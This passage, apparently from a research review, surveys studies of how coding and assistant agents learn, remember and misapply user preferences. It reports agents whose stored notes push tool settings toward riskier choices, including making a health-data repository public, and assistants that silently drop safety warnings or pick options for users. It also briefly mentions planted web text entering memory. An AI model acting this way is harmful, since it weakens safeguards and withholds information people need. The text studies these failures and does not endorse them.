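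These categories don't separate pushback about preferences from pushback about errors. Failure reports are nearly all about errors, but corrections include both "you changed the wrong file" and "actually, let's do X instead," and only the second might be a matter of taste. Rejections are also mixed, since a bare "no" may mean that the work is wrong or merely unwanted.

Other results in the study only hint at whether users push back because of personal preference or because the agent did poor work. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. Pushback was highest, at 74%, in both interface design and debugging version-control data. Taste matters a lot in interface design, though agents may also have trouble checking how a page looks, but it hardly matters in debugging. A more direct test would show the disputed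 work to other developers. If most of them also objected, the agent made an error or has a bad default, but if few did, the objection probably reflects the individual's preference.

The 45.7% is approximate because a small language model labelled the prompts. When checked against 100 human labels, the model correctly told pushback from other prompts 79% of the time. The developers were also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

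It is harder to tell how often pushback works. Another model scored 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, but developers who entirely abandoned an agent's work left no record. In one session that scored 10, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. Developers also object without saying so. Only 59.4% of agent-written code ended up in the saved version, mainly because developers left the rest out, and an agent that sees only the conversation can't tell that they did.

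Many developers object before there is any code to discard. In Claude Code, the step an agent takes when it has finished a plan and is ready to begin made up 0.1% of all agents' actions but came right before 14.7% of interruptions. A plan shows some of the open choices when the developer can still change them with a sentence.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do as well when they learn what a developer wants through conversation as when they know it from the start. They took 75 programming tasks from three existing benchmarks. In one version, the agent received every requirement at once. In the other, a language model played a terse senior developer, similar to the nitpickers in SWE-chat. It began with a vague request, inspected the agent's files and added requirements one by one. The table shows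 the share of tasks solved in each version, measured with the same tests.

| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks in conversation and took more than three times as many steps. The simulated developer's difficult manner explains only a small part of this difference. When the researchers replaced the developer with a neutral user who gave the requirements when asked, both models still solved only 29.3% of the tasks.

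The agents' initial guesses were often good. The best models' first plans already covered over 80% of a task's eventual goals, although the grading was probably generous. By the end, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the goals on average. But if a task has eight independent requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all eight only 43% of the time.

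The researchers also had a model classify the faults in 287 failed attempts. About a third were ordinary bugs, and about a third were requirements that the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Roughly 12% were not the agent's fault, because the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement.

Conversation looks much better when compared with a single message. In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 11 current agents 72 bug-fixing tasks, with up to five or eight turns depending on the task. They ran tests after every turn, and a simulated user responded to the results. GPT-6 Astra had solved 12.5% of the tasks after one turn and 81.9% after eight. Claude Opus 5 went from 25.0% to 80.6%. The first-turn scores are somewhat unfairly low, because 22 of the tasks included a second problem that came up only later. Some of the improvement also comes from having more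 attempts.

The two results are compatible. An agent that converses with the user does better than one given a single vague message but worse than one given complete instructions, which the earlier experiment on clarifying questions also found. Both benchmarks rely mainly on tests of whether the software works, so they don't measure taste. But if an agent forgets a requirement that a test will check, it seems unlikely to be more reliable about a matter of taste like the tone of an error message.

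### Whether better agents need fewer corrections

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) turned 109 recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents. A simulated user has notes on what the original developer wanted and when they spoke up, and says nothing unless the new agent's work calls for it. Counting a gentle hint as a fifth of a correction, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks and needed an average of 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and needed 2.17. Across all seven models, those that solved more tasks tended to need fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92).

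This suggests that some pushback will disappear as agents improve, but the best model still needed more than one correction per task. Better models may also need fewer corrections only because they make fewer bugs. In SWE-chat, the rate of pushback stayed roughly constant from January to September 2026, even though models improved quickly. Developers may have given better agents harder work, or much of the pushback may concern preferences, which a more capable model can't know without evidence about the person.

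All three benchmarks depend on simulated users behaving like real ones. In a test for *SWE-Together*, four people saw pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and one with the simulated user, and tried to identify the real developer. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulators can sound like a developer more easily than they can react as a particular developer would. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) had several simulators write the developer's next reply at each point in 89 recorded sessions. A language model rated how closely each reply matched the real one, from 0 to 100. The *SWE-Together* simulator scored 51.3, although its instructions included the developer's later messages, and the *SWE-INTERACT* simulator scored 35.0. A new simulator designed by Kim and colleagues scored 53.2.

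The simulators also made mistakes when they talked to new agents. The *SWE-Together* simulator passively accepted the agent's work or told it to continue at least once in 96.1% of its sessions, so it may miss corrections that a real developer would make. In 70.2% of its sessions, the *SWE-INTERACT* simulator asked for work that the real developer had never requested, which could make its tasks harder than real ones.

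Kim and colleagues then tested whether simulated users reward an agent for respecting the real developer's objections. They told one agent to repeat the actions the developer had objected to and another to avoid them, and scored both on task success and how many messages they needed. The agent that avoided the actions should usually win. It won 50.6% of comparisons with the *SWE-INTERACT* simulator and 55.6% with the *SWE-Together* simulator, neither significantly better than chance, and 66.3% with their new simulator. Although the researchers had an interest in their own design doing well, the result is a reason for caution about using the older simulators to measure how well agents adapt to individuals.

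### Preferences that form during the task

Some preferences don't exist until the agent mentions a feature the delegator didn't know about. *ACCORD* (2026) tested this in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with simulated users. For example, a shopper looking for running shoes may learn about carbon-fibre plates only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them, and then decide they want them. The simulated user reveals such a preference only if the agent brings up that feature, not in response to general questions.

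The table gives the average score for satisfying each kind of preference in completed tasks, where 1 is the maximum.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, shopping | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Unstated and flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Impossible, so the user must accept an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
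| Formed when the agent mentions something | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it doesn't satisfy them. The shopping scores in the last row may be low partly because the researchers deliberately chose features that a user would be unlikely to think of. But the pattern held for all five models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30% of scenarios. Prompting the agents to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently improve the results.

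This is another reason to show a rough version early. A developer who has no opinion about how long users should stay logged in may form one after seeing a "remember me" box on the login page.

### How long a stated preference lasts

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models follow a preference that a user stated earlier in a conversation. Suppose a user says they don't like jazz, talks about other things, and then asks what to do in New Orleans. A typical answer would recommend jazz clubs. The researchers wrote 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference, which means that a model that fails has usually gone back to its default.

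Accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% when only five exchanges separated the preference from the question. The researchers also tried adding a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating them. The table shows the accuracy of three models from 2024 on questions about where to eat while travelling.

| Model | After 10 exchanges | With a reminder | After 300 exchanges | With a reminder |
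|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten exchanges, the models could often find the preference when reminded to look for it, so the main problem was that they didn't identify it as relevant. After 300 exchanges, only o1-preview still benefited from the reminder. Zhao and colleagues also found that models followed preferences better when the user had stated several, even if some conflicted. They suspect the extra mentions drew the models' attention to preferences in general.

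Newer models still have this weakness. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the preferences of 100 invented users, with histories of up to about 247,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Performance fell significantly as the histories got longer. It also fell when users implied a preference, for example by describing a bad experience, instead of stating it. The forgotten requirements in *SWE-INTERACT* suggest that coding agents from 2026 have a similar problem.

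Applying a preference to a new kind of choice was harder still. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a person who wants cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want natural cleaning supplies. Similarly, if a developer rejects bcrypt because it adds a package, and the agent takes the objection to be only about password hashing, the developer will have to object again when the agent adds a package for sending email.

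Since reminders work, an agent may also do better if it keeps a short list of what the delegator has said during the session and checks it before each new choice. This only works for remarks the agent recognises as preferences, so it would help more with "don't add packages" than with a passing complaint about the last update.

### When a thin cue replaces the average

An agent can also infer too much from a conversation. Suppose a developer writes short, vague messages and mentions that she works as a nurse. The agent may conclude that she is a beginner and switch from the typical developer's choices to those it associates with beginners, such as a paid login service and no tests. It is still projecting a group's preferences onto her, though the group is smaller.

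In the experiments described earlier, GPT-4o's risk score changed with the investor's stated wealth, and coding agents chose different tools when the request was in Chinese. An agent that has to guess someone's wealth or expertise from their writing can put them in the wrong group, and it can also misjudge what that group wants.

Writing style is a weak clue to expertise, because the same person's style varies. For *UserSWE*, Wu and colleagues analysed 13,530 sessions in which developers used a company's coding assistant to change code. Only 19% of sessions opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. Among sessions long enough to tell, under 3% stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row. Vague messages are therefore normal and don't mark the writer as a beginner. In SWE-chat, the type that best described a developer overall matched their type in a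 given session 74.5% of the time. This figure overstates their consistency, because each session also counted towards the overall type.

Using a group's average preference helps an agent only slightly when most of the variation is within groups. Suppose a preference has a variance of 1 across all delegators, who belong to two equally large groups with averages 0.3 above and 0.3 below the overall average. An agent that assumes the overall average for everyone has a mean squared error of 1.00. If it knows the true group averages and assumes each person has their group's average, the error falls to 0.91.

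If the agent exaggerates the difference and places the groups 1 above and 1 below the average, the error rises to 1.40. In this example, using the person's group is worse than ignoring it if the agent believes the difference between groups is more than twice its real size. Even with accurate averages, an agent that treats its guess about which group the person belongs to as certain has to be right more than 75% of the time to do better than it would by using the overall average.

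The agent should therefore change its estimate only slightly in response to a cue such as an occupation, and direct evidence should override that cue. If the nurse asks for tests, the agent should write them and stop treating her as a beginner. It could also ask how much detail she wants.

### What ends with the session

Conversation gives an agent evidence that stored information can't, because the delegator is reacting to the current task. A record of past choices can't include a preference a developer forms on first seeing the login page, or a deadline that came up this morning. If the agent misunderstands a remark, the developer can explain it before other work depends on the mistake.

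The agent loses most of this evidence when the session ends, unless something saves it. Sessions in SWE-chat average about 13 prompts, which would include about six cases of pushback at the overall rate. Since 78% of the developers contributed more than one session, many could meet the same default again. A later agent can see from the code that the app uses scrypt, but not that the developer dislikes added packages.

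One-off requests, such as keeping changes small before a launch, should expire, but an agent that starts each session afresh also loses lasting preferences.

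## Whether memory corrects a wrong guess or makes it permanent

An agent with memory can carry a developer's objection into later sessions. If it saves the right lesson, a developer who rejected an added package for hashing passwords won't have to reject another one for sending email. But an agent that saves the wrong lesson can repeat its mistake in sessions where the developer has said nothing to correct it.

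Designers of learning agents often compared an agent that had notes about a person with one that had none. General advice might have helped just as much as the notes, so that comparison can't show whether the notes helped because they described that particular person.

### Personal notes and general advice

In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) gave agents notes about the right developer, the wrong developer or developers in general. They used 206 SWE-chat sessions by 13 developers, keeping only sessions whose starting code they could restore. They set aside a random fifth of each developer's sessions as test tasks and turned the rest into a "skill", a short file of guidance that the agent reads before it starts. A program drafts the skill by searching the developer's messages for set patterns, such as the way they word corrections. A language model then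 checks the draft against the sessions and keeps only rules supported by messages from at least two sessions.

In each test, the agent received the developer's original first message. A simulated developer had a summary of everything the real one had asked for and could follow up, for up to six total turns. Claude Opus 5.5 scored how well the agent completed the task, from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the random split five times, which gave 210 replays for each kind of guidance.

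| Guidance | Average score | Replays with a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own skill | 67.64 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's skill, picked at random | 67.75 | 27.6% |
| One skill pooled from all developers | 68.38 | 30.0% |

Only the pooled skill beat no guidance by a statistically significant margin. Its lead over the developer's own skill was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that pooled guidance is better. A stranger's skill did as well as the developer's own, and leaving a developer's own sessions out of the pool made no difference to the score (68.37). Any benefit therefore probably came from advice that suits most developers.

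The personal skills were mostly accurate. Two doctoral students checked 91 claims from ten of them, and each found at least weak support for about 87% in the developer's sessions. But an accurate claim may also be true of nearly everyone else. For example, the agent can't learn how a developer differs from the average from a note that they want it to finish what they asked for.

The score is also only a rough measure of taste, because it reflects whether the agent completed the task. A choice that suited the developer would raise it only if they had asked for that choice in the original session. Follow-ups come closer to measuring pushback, and personal skills didn't reliably reduce them. Huang and colleagues tried eight pairings of a model that wrote the skills and a model that used them. Follow-ups became more common in four pairings and less common in the other four. The average score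 rose in six, but significantly in only one.

Personal skills looked better when the developer had done similar work before. For one of the five random splits, the researchers counted how many of the developer's past sessions were related to each test task. The table shows how many points higher or lower the developer's own skill scored than each alternative.

| Related past sessions | Tasks | Against the pooled skill | Against no skill | Against another developer's |
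|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −8.0 | −6.3 | +15.0 |
| 1 or 2 | 16 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 11 | −7.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 6 or more | 12 | +5.7 | +10.2 | +8.9 |

The developer's own skill scored an average of 5.5 points below the pooled one on the 30 tasks with fewer than six related sessions, and 5.7 points above it on the other 12. The weighting formula predicts this switch as observations of the individual build up. It also suggests that only observations of similar choices should count towards *n*. An agent with records of fifty past sessions may still have little evidence of what a developer wants when they ask for their first payment page.

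Twelve tasks from one split are too few to rely on, though, because a ten-point difference can easily arise by chance. The tasks may also come mainly from a few prolific developers. The result justifies running a larger study, but it is only a weak reason to prefer personal notes after the sixth session.

### Remembering a preference without using it

An agent can also save the right information and still go back to its default. Suppose a user asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions the user's peanut allergy, and the assistant records the allergy in its memory. In a later session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

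*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) separately tests whether agents recall and whether they use 1,000 preferences of 50 invented users. In the recall test, the user asks about the preference directly, for example whether they have seasonal allergies. In the use test, the user asks for something the preference should affect, such as a location and packing list for a spring picnic. An agent passes the use test if a judge model finds that its answer takes better account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory.

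The best of the 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its prompt, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The next table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was best at recall. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled | Acted on, if recalled | Recalled and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
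| Stated it directly | 99.5% | 71.9% | 72% |
| Mentioned it in passing during another task | 56.1% | 47.1% | 26% |
| Talked around it without naming it | 80.9% | 52.2% | 42% |

The second row is probably closest to how developers reveal what they want, since they usually talk about the task rather than themselves. At these rates, about three in four passing mentions would not affect a later answer.

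The form in which an agent receives its memories strongly affects how often it acts on them. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled when its prompt contained the full history, and on 54.6% with Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. All systems were weakest at acting on health and therapy preferences, even though they recalled these about as well as other preferences.

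These rates may be somewhat too low, because an agent whose default already suited the user had little room to improve on it. Most of the memory systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. But newer coding agents have the same fault. In the TellOnce tests, agents repeated a developer's rule in their plans and then broke it.

If an assistant doesn't apply a saved note about style, the harm is small, since the developer gets the default and has to repeat the correction. The failure is more serious when someone has come to depend on the memory. For example, a user who has heard the assistant describe their allergy correctly may stop checking its recipes for the allergen.

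### Using a preference where it doesn't apply

Assistants also make the opposite mistake of applying a remembered preference where it doesn't fit. For example, a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave four models a request with one stored preference and told them to judge whether it applied. When it didn't, the models correctly ignored it in 6–38% of cases, compared with 86% for people. The researchers sorted the faults in the answers into five types. Two were common, namely limiting suggestions to what the preference covers (a "filter bubble") and adding redundant suggestions. Ignoring a relevant preference was rare. The other two types were suggesting something impractical and repeating the preference needlessly.

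People don't always like answers that draw on their memories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants supplied their recent ChatGPT questions and notes about their lives. They then compared pairs of answers from the same model, one written with the notes and one without, under three sets of instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
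|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers picked pairs in which memory changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday use, where memory often changes little. People were also only moderately consistent. When ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Still, participants could favor an answer for fitting them, and under ordinary instructions they were about as likely to prefer one that ignored their memories. Under those instructions, people preferred the answer with memory for GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but the answer without it for Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%).

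Automatic judges chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the participants did. Many designers of memory systems use language models to judge their results, so they probably report larger improvements than users would notice.

A user in a conversation at least sees the answer, but few people who delegate to a coding agent inspect the settings it chooses for its tools. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied whether notes about someone's private life change those settings in unrelated work. They invented 105 tasks in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and software. Each task came with five or six notes that reflected one personal trait: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk or self-reliance. In one task, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue for a user who habitually skims novels,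 and it might set the data check to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" because of that habit.

The MemDrift benchmark measures the share of critical settings that change for the worse when an agent has notes, compared with the same agent without them. All eight models drifted. Depending on the model, the rate was 0.05–0.12 with neutral notes about everyday life and 0.38–0.83 with notes about the trait.

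These rates describe a worst case. An automated process rewrote each scenario over up to four attempts to find the version that changed GPT-5.2's settings most, so we can't use the results to estimate how often ordinary memories cause such changes. But most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2 did, so the effect isn't specific to that model. It isn't specific to the scenarios' wording either. When Dabas and colleagues swapped notes between tasks that tested the same trait, so that the notes no longer shared key words with the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

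Similar drift can occur with real tools. A program scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as having settings that a personal trait might influence. The researchers copied 50 of the flagged tools and searched for notes that would cause drift. They found such notes for 42 of them, but for only 3 of 50 tools that the program hadn't flagged. In one example, a note about risk tolerance led the agent to make a code repository public even though health-privacy law covered its contents.

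An agent might store "comfortable with risk" because a developer books nonrefundable flights, then skip a database backup because of that note, even though the bookings only showed how the developer plans holidays.

### Missing warnings and choices made for the user

A preference that a person did express can also do harm when the agent applies it to questions they weren't thinking about. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday decisions. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator out of the rain, and the answer should warn about carbon monoxide, which the user didn't mention. Twenty of the decisions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, depend on the user's priorities, so the assistant should explain the tradeoff.

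The table shows the effect of adding a one-line note to an assistant's memory that the user prefers short, simple answers. The last column covers the 20 decisions that depend on the user's priorities. For these decisions, at most 3% of answers with neutral memory picked an option without giving the tradeoff.

| Model | Missed critical information, neutral memory | Missed it, with the added line | Picked an option for the user, with the added line |
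|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out critical information gave no sign of the omission. When a parent of two young children asked whether to fly to Edinburgh or go by train, Gemini recommended the train because it was better for their carbon footprint. The parent's only stated preference was for a brief answer, and they may care more about the fare or the journey time.

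Most of the information was lost because the answers got shorter. Across the models, stored notes about the user made an answer 14 percentage points more likely to omit something critical, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. Short answers can still be safe, as when Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and kept the warning about distance from the house.

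In another condition, the models wrote the notes themselves. While getting help with something like a dinner menu or a parking form, the user remarked that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models saved this in 78–100% of cases. GPT-6 Luna began its note with "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult", then recommended gentle language and tasks that don't feel overwhelming. Four of the five models missed critical information more often in later answers on unrelated subjects, by 5 to 14 points. Some of that increase came from having any earlier conversation. Only DeepSeek did clearly worse than it did after the same conversation without the remark, by 8 points.

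DeepSeek's reasoning traces suggest why. When its memory described the user as anxious, with or without a preference for short answers, 61–78% of the traces included an explicit decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1% when the memory was neutral. Where the memory included no such preference, the user hadn't asked for less information. The model treated an assumption about what anxious people want as this person's preference, which is projection from a group. Someone who finds forms stressful may want every deadline and penalty spelled out.

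Cahyono concedes that language models wrote and graded the scenarios, that no expert in medicine, law or finance checked them, and that the study doesn't demonstrate actual harm. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan based on each answer, most omissions didn't lead to worse plans, presumably because the model already had the missing information. The tests also covered only fairly cheap models. Text that somebody else plants in a web page or document can enter memory too, and some agents then treat it as the user's wish.

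### How a remark hardens into a fact

These failures occur because the agent saves a preference without the circumstances that prompted it. Suppose a developer writes, "keep it short, I'm on my phone". The agent saves a note that the developer prefers short answers but doesn't mention the phone. A month later, the developer asks for a plan to move the accounts to a new database. The memory system retrieves the note because it seems to match the request, and the agent reads it alongside instructions the developer gave that morning. The agent can't tell that the note came from a single remark made on a phone, so it shortens the plan and perhaps drops the step for restoring the old data.

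Dabas and colleagues found that three widely used memory systems, including Mem0, often removed the personal context when they saved a preference, stored the preference as a general directive, and later retrieved it because of a superficial similarity to the task. In Llama 3.3 70B, notes about a user's trait shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. When the researchers pushed the activity back, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of the 66 cases where it had drifted.

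Entrenchment begins if the agent then saves the outcome as further evidence. Take the earlier example of how much testing a delegator wants, with an average of 0, a true preference of 2, and a population mean that counts as four observations. Suppose the agent works to the average for ten sessions, the developer doesn't notice, and the agent records each session as a sign that they want 0. The developer then starts to object. After *k* objections, the agent's expected estimate is

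2*k* / (*k* + 4) if it saved nothing from the silent sessions, and 2*k* / (*k* + 14) if it saved all ten.

The developer has to object 4 times in the first case and 14 times in the second to move the estimate halfway to the truth. The agent has made its own default harder to change without learning anything about the developer. The experiments in this section didn't follow agents for long enough to observe such a loop, but the only two conditions it requires do occur: people fail to object to choices they don't want, and learning agents such as CIPHER treat a lack of edits as agreement.

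An agent can avoid this error by saving only what the developer said or did, and it also has to keep the source. ToM-SWE stores the original sessions and TellOnce requires a quotation for every rule, so either could trace a doubtful note back to the original remark.

### Notes with evidence, scope and status

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts this information in the note itself. Each record has four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the scope in which it applies, and its status (active, replaced by a later preference, or withdrawn). The scope of an order for oat milk might be a single delivery. A taste for spicy food might be marked "retracted", with a reference to the message in which the user withdrew it.

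A small trained model writes the records. It reads the user's history and the current request, then passes on only the claims relevant to that request. On 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences changed over time, an agent with these records answered 53.7% correctly, compared with 48.9% for the best competing memory system. An agent given the whole history did better, at 56.9%, but the history was about 60 times as long as the records.

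Most of the improvement came from selecting notes for the request. When the writer had no access to the request, accuracy fell to about 40%. Recording evidence, scope and status contributed little. When Lu and colleagues retrained the system to write plain bullet points without these fields, accuracy dropped by 1.3 points with one agent and 1.9 with another. In a second benchmark, covering deliveries and travel bookings, one agent succeeded in all four attempts on 17.3% of tasks with the plain notes and 13.1% with the full records. The researchers also report that the system still makes mistakes with retracted preferences.

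Labels are therefore a weak remedy if the agent is left to interpret them. They also let the delegator check the note, a benefit these scores don't measure. A developer who sees only that they "prefer small changes" may agree and move on. If the record adds that the note is based on one message from before the June launch, the developer can see that it should have expired.

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built more of the judgment into the memory system, which sorts what it learns into three layers. Stable values should last for months, contextual preferences belong to one project or subject, and transient goals belong to a single session. Each layer fades at its own rate. At the rates the researchers chose, and ignoring a further adjustment that the system learns, a stable value keeps 93% of its strength after a week without new support, a contextual preference 50% and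 a transient goal 3%.

When a new remark contradicts an old note, the system chooses among six actions:

1. Keep the old note.
2. Add a new one.
3. Narrow the old note to a particular setting.
4. Replace the old note.
5. Hold the remark in quarantine, where it can't affect any answer, until something else supports it.
6. Ask the user.

The third action, narrowing a note, matters most for one-off requests. Someone who usually wants detailed explanations may ask for brevity in a daily team meeting. A memory that can only keep or replace a note will get one of the two situations wrong. In test cases where the user had switched settings, CAPTURE narrowed the note 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that marks old notes as superseded.

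CAPTURE also made fewer false changes. It treated 8.9% of the sarcastic remarks, typos and other weak hints in the test as real preferences, compared with 41.2% for a system that relied on the most recent remark. It followed slightly fewer genuine changes of mind, 83.5% against 85.7%. Much of the improvement probably comes from training on labelled examples of each case. A simpler model that the researchers trained on the same examples, without the layers, adopted 12.4% of the weak hints and followed 82.1% of the genuine changes.

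The researchers generated that test themselves, so they also tried CAPTURE on a separate benchmark with 360 simulated users, whose preferences changed over about six months. CAPTURE scored 0.72 for resolving contradictions, against 0.65 for the system that marks notes as superseded. In a study with 40 real people over two to three weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with answers based on CAPTURE's memory at 4.1 on average, against 3.8 for the same competitor. These gains are modest. When the researchers replayed the participants' histories, they used stored labels to answer every question the system asked correctly, whereas real users would sometimes be busy or unsure.

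CAPTURE asked a question in 7.8% of interactions in the main test. If it stored "keep this change small" as transient, a wrong guess about the request would disappear by default. In most memory systems, it would stay until somebody found it.

### Deciding what matters before reading the profile

Another approach is to leave the notes unchanged and control when the agent uses them. A simple instruction helps only partly. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to classify each memory by relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones, the share of critical settings that got worse fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral notes.

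A separate filter, which removes irrelevant notes before the agent sees them, caught every harmful note in MemDrift. That test was easy because, by design, none of the notes applied. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61.0% of the relevant notes and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant note that a filter could easily miss was that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet. If 5 of the 50 notes in a memory are relevant to the task, a filter with these error rates would pass about three relevant notes and four or five irrelevant ones.

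Cahyono tested a two-stage answer. The model first lists one to three points that the user must know, using the question and the facts of the user's situation but not their personality or preferred style. It then writes the answer in the user's preferred style and has to include those points. In this test, the memory described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep the answer simple. The table shows how often answers missed critical information.

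| Model | No remedy | Instruction never to omit it | Two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The instruction also told models to admit when they had left out details, and they mostly did that instead of restoring the missing content. The two-stage answer restored more of that content than the instruction did for every model except Haiku, for which the two remedies worked about equally well. It also reduced how often models made choices for the user, from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to none for Haiku. It requires one extra model call, and no model returned to its rate with neutral memory.

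Cahyono tested written advice, so we don't yet know whether the same order of work would protect tool settings. A coding agent following that order would first decide which safeguards a database migration needs, and only then look up how the developer likes names, comments and reports. Facts about the developer's situation belong in the first step. If a hosting company copies the database every night, the agent needs to know that before it decides on a backup. A note that the developer is relaxed about risk can wait until the agent has chosen the safeguards. If the note seems to conflict with one of them, the agent should ask the developer.

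## Whether agents follow repository conventions over their defaults

A coding agent that has no notes about its delegator can still learn from the project's code how to make many of the choices the task leaves open. If every page of an app reports errors the same way, an agent adding user accounts can do the same, even if its default is different. Whether this helps the delegator depends on how readily agents follow existing code over their defaults and how well that code matches what the delegator wants.

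*Precedent or Intent?* provides the most direct evidence, from 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol.

### Integer or string identifiers

The researchers built a small web app that tracks projects and their tasks. Three files let other programs create, update and list tasks, and three more do the same for projects. The agent has to add a feature that fetches a single task. The reply must include the task's identifier, which the agent can format as an integer (`1`) or a string (`"1"`). Hidden tests accept both. A delegator may still care, because a program that receives `1` from one part of the app and `"1"` from another may not treat them as the same task.

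The experiment has three stages.

1. The researchers delete the six existing files, so that the agent has no example to copy, and record its default.
2. They restore the files and rewrite some of them to use strings, varying how many they change and which ones.
3. They make all six files use integers, then ask for strings in the new feature through a written rule, a code example, both or neither.

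They ran each condition 15 times and tested five other pairs of equivalent implementations the same way, but the third stage covered only two pairs and two agents.

| Open choice | Default of all four agents | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Integer | String |
| Names of fields | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Names of true/false fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the reply | The task's details alone | The details inside a field called `data` |
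| Missing task | Return the error on the spot | Pass it to a central error handler |
| Finding a priority's label | Look it up in a dictionary | Go through a chain of if/else tests |

### How existing code displaces a default

With no examples to copy, the agents made the default choice in 359 of 360 trials. The researchers point out that each default is the most direct way to write the feature. For instance, a stored integer can be sent as it is, but sending a string requires a conversion. The agents may agree because these choices are simple, not only because programmers favour them or the models had similar training.

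When all six files used the opposite implementation, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 trials. The default they almost always chose in an empty project had practically no effect in one with a uniform convention. Studies of what agents choose in new projects, such as those by Ong and Vikati, may therefore be a poor guide to what the same agents do in established ones.

Real projects are often inconsistent, so the researchers also tested cases where the task files and the project files used different implementations. The table shows how often agents adopted an implementation that only some of the files used.

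| Files using that implementation | If they were task files | If they were project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
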